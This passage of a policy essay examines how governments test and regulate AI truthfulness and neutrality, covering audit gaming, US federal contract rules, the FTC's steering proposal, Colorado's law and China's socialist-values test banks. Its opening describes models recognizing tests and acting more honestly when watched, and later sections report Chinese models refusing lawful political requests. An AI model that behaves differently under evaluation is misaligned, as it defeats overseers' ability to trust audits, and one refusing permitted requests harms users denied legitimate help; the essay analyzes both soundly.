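Once a test has legal consequences, developers have a reason to raise their scores in the easiest way. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of their examples and held back 500 to detect models that did suspiciously well on the public ones. This catches a firm that trains on the published questions, but not one that writes thousands of new questions in the same six styles and teaches its model to be honest whenever a conversation looks like those.

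A firm could also change the system prompt. In the same research, adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised a small Llama model's honesty score by about 12 points. A company could include that instruction for the audit and delete it afterwards, unless the auditor tested the product customers use. Rozado and Tetlock propose, in good faith, using their own measures as rewards during training. That might make models fairer, but a regulator who then used the same measures would learn mainly that training had improved the scores on those measures. The regulator would need different questions to find out whether the models were also fairer in other ways.

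Models may also behave differently during a test without anybody planning it. xAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that a system may change its behavior if it can recognize a testing environment. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models often recognize questionnaires as tests. When they asked models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, and many gave the multiple-choice format as the clue. Telling the models that a university auditor was asking barely changed their answers, as one would expect if they already treated the questions as an audit.

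A language model can learn from its training data to recognize a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this in emissions tests, and investigators could find the code. With a language model, there may be no such code to find and perhaps no one at fault. Passing an honesty test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one. A lie to an inspector is evidence of dishonesty even if the chatbot recognized the test, but a chatbot that is honest with an inspector may not be as honest with a lonely teenager. Inspectors can narrow this gap by posing as varied users over long conversations, or by sampling real conversations, which would require them to read what people tell a chatbot in private.

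### From most to least testable

A chatbot's claim to be human is the easiest breach to establish, because no chatbot is human and an inspector needs only the transcript. Inspectors should test for it in several languages and late in long conversations. The law should say whether a user who requests a human character in a story has agreed to the pretense. Adam's Law bans claims of consciousness, which are just as easy to find in a transcript, but no inspector can establish that they are false.

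The next test is whether a model **contradicts its own belief**. The inspector needs a settled fact and a model that answers neutral questions about it consistently, and she has to accept the model's behavior as a stand-in for belief. She can then show a judge two of the model's statements that can't both be true.

**Flattery** is harder to test for because no single reply proves it. Comparing replies to different users can show that a chatbot adjusts its praise or opinions to please people, but a regulator would still have to rely on teachers, psychologists or parents to judge how much praise is too much.

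Neutrality is the hardest to test. An inspector has to choose the questions, decide which ones have a factual answer, and define balance for the rest, and people with different politics will dispute all of those choices. Turnabout tests avoid some of these disputes by checking only for a double standard, but a model could pass them all and still give an answer on abortion that half the country considers biased.

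## American federal rules on truthful and neutral AI

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which left federal officials to judge whether an AI model is truthful and neutral. Officials have since reworded the standard four times for government contracts, and the FTC has proposed a related standard for AI products sold to the public. The rewordings are evidence about who controls a standard of truth after a government adopts it.

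### Two principles and a list of objectionable ideas

The order covers large language models that federal agencies buy. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out such orders, restated the order's two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

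Many Americans would probably accept both principles as written. But the ideas that Trump's order names as objectionable all come from one side of American politics. Its example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it associates with critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Trump did have a real failure to complain about, because one model changed the race or sex of popes and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them.

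Some of the listed ideas include factual claims, so the two principles can conflict. For example, a federal employee might ask a chatbot whether employers call back applicants with distinctively Black names less often than equally qualified applicants with white-sounding names. Large field experiments in the United States have found that, on average, they do. Truth-seeking requires the chatbot to report this, but an official who regards systemic racism as a dogma could call that answer ideological. The principles include no rule for deciding which view the official should take.

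### From an order to a contract

Vought issued his memorandum, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures, and every new contract for a language model must address compliance with the principles. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the memorandum to them where feasible.

Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model card or something similar, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask about any changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of non-federal governments, such as Colorado or the European Union.

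So far this is a mild, mostly procedural mandate, since many developers already publish these documents and Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. The contract terms are stricter. Agencies should make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vought didn't define a neutral answer or set a passing score, so each agency must judge what counts as a violation. His memorandum expires after two years unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

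The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts agencies use to buy commercial products, then wrote standard contract language. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026, a revised draft in June, and a version for immediate use around October 1.

| Version | Duty | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Models "shall be" truthful and neutral | No manipulation in favor of dogmas "such as DEI"; no built-in judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them |
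| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | Contracts must address compliance with both principles | The same, without the DEI example |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" named again; no exception for judgments the user requests or can see |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | "Ideological dogma" in general, with a list of ways a developer might introduce it |
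| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually | No ban on partisan or ideological judgments |

The March draft had left out the order's exception, which let a developer build a moral or political judgment into its model as long as users could readily see that it had done so. Under a literal reading of the draft, the same developer would have broken its contract by being open about its values.

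The March draft would also have let GSA change the standard later. It required contractors to carry out, on request and as far as possible, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. A new OMB director could have redefined neutrality halfway through a three-year contract. The draft also prohibited the AI system from refusing a request because of the company's own discretionary policies.

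### Why the wording softened

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the June draft was less demanding than the March draft in most respects but stricter on bias. GSA dropped the ban on refusals and the DEI example. But it deleted the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor had to ensure that the model was neutral rather than just make efforts to do so. It also listed training data, fine-tuning and system prompts among the places where dogma might enter.

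That promise was hard to make because many companies that sell AI to the government are resellers or integrators who didn't train the model and can't retrain it. GSA could also test a model without warning, using benchmarks that neither the seller nor the developer had seen. Pullin and colleagues note that GSA had to reveal the benchmarks only if it relied on biased answers to take action against the contractor.

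GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, several of which objected to the term "unbiased AI principles". The term has mostly disappeared from the October clause, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers factual questions with accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. A GSA spokesperson said the revisions responded to feedback, and cited clearer obligations and "commercial workability". Workability probably explains much of the change, because a company can document its efforts but can't guarantee every answer. It doesn't explain why GSA removed the DEI example in June while making the duty stricter.

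The government gave up much less of its own power. Under the October clause, it can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft let it suspend one until the contractor fixed the problem. GSA did limit contractors' financial risk. If it terminates an order for cause, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the order's value toward the cost of removing the system, which would be $1 million on a $4 million order.

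Contractors promise less under the October clause than under the June draft, but the government has more discretion over whether to keep using their products. An official who dislikes a model's answers can suspend it without identifying any principle it broke. Under the June draft, the contractor could at least have argued that a disputed answer wasn't dogma.

Like any customer, a government can stop using a product it dislikes, and it has a better claim to specify the chatbots it buys than the ones its citizens use. But if developers can't afford to maintain many versions of a model, as Purnell and Thierer argued about state laws, some may train the version they sell to everybody with the government's tests in mind.

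*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, gives an effective date of October 19 and notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again. Vought's memorandum still requires contracts to address both principles. Agencies that use the GSA clause may therefore need to add their own neutrality terms, which could differ.

### What the FTC would call deceptive

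Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, the same day Vought issued his memorandum. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC released its explanation on July 1, 2026, almost four months late (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

The proposal, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applies an old law to a new product. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The Commission reasons as follows:

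1. AI companies advertise their systems as accurate and helpful. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".
2. Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue the aims they give it, and when they ask a factual question, one of those aims is a true answer.
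3. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue a different aim leaves them with a false belief about the product. The Commission calls this steering.
4. The false belief matters because people act on the answers. The Commission cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check them any further.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many people died in a famine. If the developer trained the chatbot to understate the number out of sympathy for the government responsible, that is steering. If the chatbot gets the number wrong because of the limits of the technology, the error is a hallucination, and the Commission wouldn't treat it as deceptive because the company was trying to build an accurate product. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the company could still break the law by lying about how often such errors happen.

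This makes intention more important than accuracy. The steering theory would cover a careful developer that deliberately distorts a single answer, but not a careless one whose chatbot gets one historical question in five wrong. The negligent-falsehood standard of Evans and colleagues would also cover the careless developer. The Commission's approach spares it from judging millions of ordinary errors, but the proposal offers little to a tenant whose chatbot gives the wrong notice period.

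The famine developer could avoid liability by telling users what it had done. The disclosure can't be placed in the terms of service, and showing it only once probably won't be enough. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the disclosure must clearly correct the impression that the system aims to give the best possible answer. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. With adequate disclosure, a company could lawfully sell a communist or progressive chatbot.

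Moriarty points out that the Commission's legal analysis covers claims about AI models, not claims by them, so the Commission couldn't sue merely because a chatbot gave a left-leaning answer. But he adds that the Commission treats ordinary marketing as an implied promise that a model has no ideological slant, which means nearly every developer has made that promise. Whoever defines slant therefore decides which developers have broken it. The Commission didn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives", and critics object, for example in ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), that no model starts out neutral, so there is no baseline for measuring distortion.

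The FTC, which has five seats, voted 2 to 0 to publish the proposal and took comments until July 31. Its Federal Register entry still listed the rule as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early October.

### The case for the FTC's approach

The FTC has a good argument about hidden aims. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine can't see the chatbot's instructions and usually can't check its answer. If the developer has told it to favor one drug company, its answer may mislead her even if every sentence is true. A rule about undisclosed aims would cover this case, unlike one that covers only individual statements. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) accepts that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they reasonably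 expect. He thinks several parts of the proposal rest on sound principles but others depart significantly from the FTC's usual analysis.

FDD, a Washington think tank, called the proposal an important step and asked the Commission to go further. Its research found that American models rely too heavily on state-aligned media when answering questions about international conflicts. These outlets publish a lot and are free to read, so AI systems can easily find their articles. FDD also cites Pew research that found people who see an AI summary in a search engine click on its sources only about 1% of the time.

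FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from an adversarial government. That would help a reader who mistakes a Russian state broadcaster's account of a battle for independent reporting. It would also extend the standard beyond the Commission's theory, which concerns aims a company chose, because a model can absorb propaganda without anyone at the company intending it. Officials would also have to decide which governments count as adversaries. FDD's examples of countries that try to influence AI answers include Turkey, a NATO ally of the United States.

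Moriarty, who is much more critical of the proposal, shows how many other expectations the same reasoning could protect. Users may reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products without favoring paying partners, or to use their personal information only for the purpose they gave it for. If a later Commission treated those expectations as implied promises, it could pursue companies for breaking them without new legislation. Some consumer advocates would welcome that, but it also means the officials who write such a standard can't limit how their successors use it.

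An FTC precedent weighs against reading so much into a company's silence. In *International Harvester*, a 1980s case about tractors that could spray hot fuel on their drivers, FTC staff argued that offering a tractor for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The Commission refused to call the company's silence deceptive, because that would have expanded the idea of deception almost without limit. Instead, it found the practice unfair because of the drivers' injuries. AI companies do advertise accuracy, so their position isn't quite the same, but general words such as "helpful" are a weak basis for a promise of political neutrality.

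### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's original AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, mainly covered systems that helped decide who got a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". This included disparate impact, in which a system applies the same rule to everyone but harms one protected group more than others. Businesses using these systems also had to assess the risks, notify people and let them appeal adverse decisions. The law put few requirements on chatbots that only answered questions.

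Colorado's law never took effect in that form. xAI sued in April 2026, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On April 27, a federal court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. Legislators then repealed and replaced it. According to PPC Land, the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, centers on disclosure and consumer rights where businesses use automated decision-making, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Moriarty adds that the new law measures bias by existing federal and state civil rights laws.

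The FTC acknowledged that Colorado had materially revised its law but thought the new version raised "many of the same concerns". Companies could still be liable for discriminatory results that their customers caused by using their products. The Commission argued that fear of this liability might lead a developer to alter its system's answers without telling users, which would deceive them. Colorado can't require a company to do what federal law forbids, so on the Commission's argument, federal law would preempt the Colorado law. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that a law requiring such deception "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

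A state law that required deception would conflict with federal law, but Colorado's law doesn't require secrecy. A developer could change how its hiring tool ranks applicants, prominently disclose the change to employers, and comply with both state and federal law. The Commission's disclosure rule allows this, which weakens its argument for preemption. The Commission could reply that full disclosure is impractical and that pressure from Colorado's law makes hidden changes more likely. Arnold & Porter treats this as a possible argument that the state law is an obstacle to the federal one. No court has ruled on the theory.

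The FTC (2026) wrote when it announced its proposal that Colorado's law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models to advance "the state's ideological objectives". Nine civil- and human-rights organizations in turn accused the FTC of partisanship. They told it in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) that its proposal "originates from partisan priorities" rather than from any study or investigation. They pointed out that Trump had already told the Commission what to conclude in his order, and that the Commission cited no consumer whom a company had deceived while trying to obey a state AI law.

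Both accusations have some basis. Colorado's legislators made a value judgment when they decided that a neutral rule with unequal results could count as discrimination. Trump made one when he listed systemic racism among the ideas behind a dogma. A developer that sells the same hiring tool in Denver and to a federal agency has to satisfy two governments that each consider their own position unbiased. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in *Public Comment re*, warned from a free-market perspective that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if the remaining one still burdens innovation and expression.

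### Whether correcting bias makes a system less accurate

Much of this dispute is about whether developers make AI systems less accurate when they reduce discrimination. The FTC worries that they do. NCLC, a consumer-law group, disagrees in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. Its director of racial justice advocacy, Odette Williamson, says that testing AI systems and removing bias makes them "more accurate, not less". Reducing discrimination lowers accuracy in some cases and raises it in others.

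Suppose a landlord's screening tool assesses 1,000 Black applicants and 1,000 white ones, and 900 in each group would pay their rent. The tool learned from old records shaped by discrimination, so it rejects 180 of the Black applicants who would pay but only 45 of the white applicants who would. If the developer corrects the tool so that it rejects 45 such applicants in each group, and nothing else changes, it makes 135 fewer mistakes and is both fairer and more accurate.

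Now suppose that two groups of 1,000 applicants really do differ. One has lower incomes, so 800 of its members would pay their rent, compared with 900 in the other, and the tool predicts perfectly who would pay. The Commission's worry is justified in this case, because a developer who wants equal approval rates has to introduce at least 100 wrong decisions, for example by approving 100 people who wouldn't pay.

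The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law doubts that AI systems can reliably forecast human behavior at all, so a hypothetical perfect tool is a poor guide to real ones. The committee cites considerable evidence of bias in systems used in lending, housing and health care. A corrected tool may also appear less accurate when a developer tests it against the same discriminatory records, even though it predicts rent payments better.

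The Colorado law probably doesn't require the 100 wrong decisions either. Under American disparate impact law, a business can usually defend an unequal result by showing that its practice serves a legitimate need and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. A developer worried about lawsuits might still equalize the results. If it then advertised the tool as the most accurate available, the landlord would have a fair complaint, and the FTC could pursue it without displacing the Colorado law.

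The worst consequence of the Commission's approach may be that companies do less to comply with civil rights laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law fears this will happen because compliance itself could expose them to FTC action. A developer that wanted to correct the first screening tool might worry that an official would call the correction ideological. Its lawyers could advise it to leave the tool unchanged, and the tool would then turn away 135 reliable tenants.

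### Whether a statute would have constrained officials

Congress hasn't voted on any of these standards. GSA issued its clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. A bill in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove that moratorium. According to Moriarty, Executive Order 14365 was an attempt to achieve by other means what had failed in Congress.

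The FTC's proposal gives some reason to think a statute would have helped. Section 5 is broad, but decades of decisions have given "deceptive" a fairly settled meaning, and the Commission had to work within it. It couldn't forbid ideological models, so it proposed to punish companies for misleading customers about them, with disclosure as a defense. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, stressed that the Commission must still show a material misrepresentation likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. GSA, which had no comparable text to limit it, changed the contractor's duty from "commercial efforts" to "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" in seven months.

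A statute would also have given federal judges the final say on what its terms meant, because since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress had banned "ideological dogma" in AI, a company could have asked a judge whether an answer about hiring discrimination qualified. But the judge would have had little guidance, and until the ruling, officials would have had nearly as much discretion as they have now. A statute would constrain them much more if it specified the tests, required agencies to publish their benchmarks and let companies challenge a failing result.

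A statute would have been slower to fix. GSA abandoned the worst parts of its March draft within a few months because companies complained and no legislature had to vote. If Congress had enacted the March wording, contractors would probably still be promising to keep their models free of "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

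## China's requirement that AI uphold socialist values

Chinese officials have turned a political value into questions that an assessor can score, while American officials have struggled to settle on wording for neutral AI. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The Measures don't specify which duty takes priority when the two conflict.

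The Communist Party officially lists twelve core socialist values, including democracy, freedom, patriotism and honesty. Article 4 adds a list of banned content rather than requiring chatbots to promote each value. The list includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information".

Seven government departments issued the Measures without a vote by a legislature. In April 2023, they asked for comments on a draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which would have banned false information whether or not it was harmful. The Decoder reported that the milder final version dropped a threat of fines up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and asked companies for effective measures rather than guaranteed results. GSA softened its contract clause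 in much the same way.

### From a value to a question bank

The phrase "core socialist values" gives developers little guidance on its own. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on November 1, 2025, and builds on a technical document from February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The "T" marks a recommended standard rather than a compulsory one, and the detailed test methods are in an appendix "for reference". But the standard is meant to support the filing process that public chatbots must go through, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

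The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, obscenity, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
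| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company writes its own test questions and must update them at least once a month. It needs three banks:

- **Risky questions.** The bank holds at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the risks. They check this by hand and again with software.
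- **Questions to refuse.** The bank holds at least 500, covering the first two groups in the table. Assessors draw at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
- **Questions to answer.** The bank again holds at least 500. Assessors draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The company should also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. It may not train on any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy".

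Unlike a rule that only punishes falsehoods, the third bank also penalizes refusals to answer. A chatbot that refused everything would do very well on the first two tests but fail the third. The questions it has to answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't simply train a model to avoid politics. In practice, the limit on refusals requires the model to discuss the political system without harming the national image.

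A model can pass even if it fails every question on one risk, because the 90% threshold applies to all 31 risks together. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on age discrimination, and the model gives a discriminatory answer to every one. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The model would lose only about 2.5 percentage points and could easily pass.

### Accuracy without a score

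The standard sets no general pass rate for accuracy. Developers must use technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and assessors check that the company's technical plans include them. Only gross inaccuracy counts as one of the 31 risks, and only in sensitive services such as medicine. Another listed risk is "false and harmful information", which, read literally, covers only falsehoods that are also harmful.

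Suppose a student asks a chatbot how many people died in the famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Historians estimate that tens of millions died. If the chatbot gives the historians' figures and blames Mao's policies, an assessor might record harm to the national image, but the assessor may find no violation if it gives a far lower figure. A developer who wants the chatbot to pass the assessment therefore has a reason to prefer the less accurate answer.

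"Mainstream perception" is also a poor substitute for truth in a country where the state restricts what most people can read. A false official account could become the mainstream one, and a model that repeated it would meet the standard.

### Taking a chatbot through filing

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to launch a chatbot. The Measures require a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which officials interpret broadly. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the process from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024:

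1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It makes a second, more demanding filing. This includes a safety self-assessment, its rules for labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives test accounts to the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials, or possibly an outside agency working for them, test the chatbot before launch.
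4. If the CAC isn't satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again. It can't formally fail, but it can't launch either, and some companies may repeat this step for a long time.
5. Once the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list.

The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, including whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward documents to Beijing. Scholars also disagree about whether this is a license or a registration. "License" seems more accurate, since the CAC can keep a chatbot offline until it approves the answers.

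Foreign companies also file. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed its filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones, on July 8, 2026, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026).

The CAC had accepted 748 services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that the total had reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026, and that local offices had registered another 955 applications built on models already filed. Accepted services include DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). These figures are good evidence that a government can administer a value mandate on a large scale while its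 AI industry keeps growing. But the CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up.

Chatbots may also need coaching to pass the test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that provide this coaching. A coached model may do better on the test than with real users.

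Officials continue to supervise AI services after launch. Providers that find illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report the problem. Under a September 2025 guide described in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, they must immediately report serious violations of socialist values that happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might harm society. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. In June 2025, Shanghai officials summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, a chatbot app, because its virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

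The CAC also ran a national campaign against AI abuse from April to July 2025. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### How the models answer

Pan and Xu, who study Chinese politics at American universities, put 145 political questions to four Chinese models and five American ones from 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

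When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the answers the Chinese models gave were badly wrong. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

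Refusals are much rarer across a wider range of subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025. The topics it refused included Chinese political ones, such as the persecution of intellectuals. Most users may therefore seldom notice the restrictions.

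A refusal can come from a filter rather than the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that DeepSeek's developer interface withheld an answer and returned the error message "Content Exists Risk".

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and tested newer models on them. The requests varied in whether the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country, whether it supported or opposed the government, and whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organize other people. The versions for different countries differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

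In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in a fictional country. For instance, Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the petition was set in China. In Chinese, the difference between countries was much smaller, partly because the models often deflected requests instead of openly refusing them, which an inspector who counted only refusals would miss.

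The models also refused 54% of requests to organize people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support. A peaceful rally for a government policy does not obviously violate socialist values. The result fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about citizens organizing than about criticism.

But the models were stricter about criticism than that research would predict. They refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone, even though three of the four could tell the difference. When the researchers asked them to classify such criticism, those three correctly labeled it non-mobilizing about 95% of the time.

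The national standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. Many of these refusals therefore appear to violate it. Tests of the 5% limit may miss them because companies choose the questions in their own banks and can leave out lawful criticism. Developers also risk more by giving one forbidden answer than by refusing many questions unnecessarily.

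### Whether the mandate caused the difference

Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from censored text, even if nobody trained them to refuse. The Nature paper *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that these models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Both come from American companies, so slanted training data can apparently influence a model without a government mandate.

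Training data explains the refusals less well than China's rules do. Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin made much more difference than the language of the question. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions about China, so Chinese developers' general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the Measures, refused least. This is weak evidence that the Measures increased refusals, because it is a single model and its academic origins might explain the result. Liu and colleagues found that American models refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, which China's rules can't easily explain.

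The mandate probably increased refusals on Chinese politics, though nobody has shown this with a causal design. Its effect on accuracy is less certain. Pan and Xu rated 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' responses as completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models they rated, so the ranges overlap. Refusals complicate the comparison, because a model that refuses more has fewer chances to be wrong. Baichuan, for example, refused about 60% of the time and had a complete inaccuracy rate of about 8%. If that 8% is a share of all its responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of its answers were completely inaccurate (8.32 ÷ 39.77).

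All 145 questions were about China, so the study is not evidence that Chinese models are worse at unrelated subjects such as chemistry. It does show that a model can pass China's tests and still give false answers about politics, since DeepSeek completed its filing and had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22%.

### The government's case and the problem of consensus

The Chinese central government gives fairly ordinary reasons for the Measures. It says it wants to encourage AI while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and it promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, so any government would worry about the answers they get. Of the 31 risks in the standard, 23 concern discrimination, commercial violations, personal rights or bad answers in sensitive services,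 and many democracies regulate these too.

Chinese leaders would also deny that they legislated before the public agreed. In a 2014 speech at Peking University, Xi Jinping presented the core socialist values as a common denominator for a country of 1.3 billion people and 56 ethnic groups. If he is right, the mandate enforces an existing consensus. Many Chinese citizens may share these values.

Outsiders can't check whether citizens' support for these values is sincere, and the government may not be able to either. People who fear punishment may publicly support views they privately reject, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Suppose 60% of citizens sincerely support a value and three-quarters of the rest pretend to. A poll will then show 90% support, just as it would in a country where 90% were sincere. Free argument helps distinguish the two cases, because people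 who disagree can find one another and say so. Devlin's jury would likewise tell us little if some jurors were afraid to speak.

The Measures let users complain about a service that breaks the rules, but provide no way to contest the values. The mandate may also make public opinion harder to observe. Anyone can notice a deleted post and researchers can count deletions, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments have often tolerated some criticism because it reveals grievances and failed policies. If a chatbot won't help a citizen write a complaint about her local hospital, officials in Beijing are less likely to hear about the problem.

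## State rules on chatbot honesty and the free-speech limits on them

American states have adopted much narrower rules than China's, and companies can ask judges to strike them down. Legislators in California, New York and Iowa have voted to stop chatbots from deceiving or manipulating people in particular ways, mostly to protect children. How much of this legislation survives will depend on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech.

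### Four laws compared

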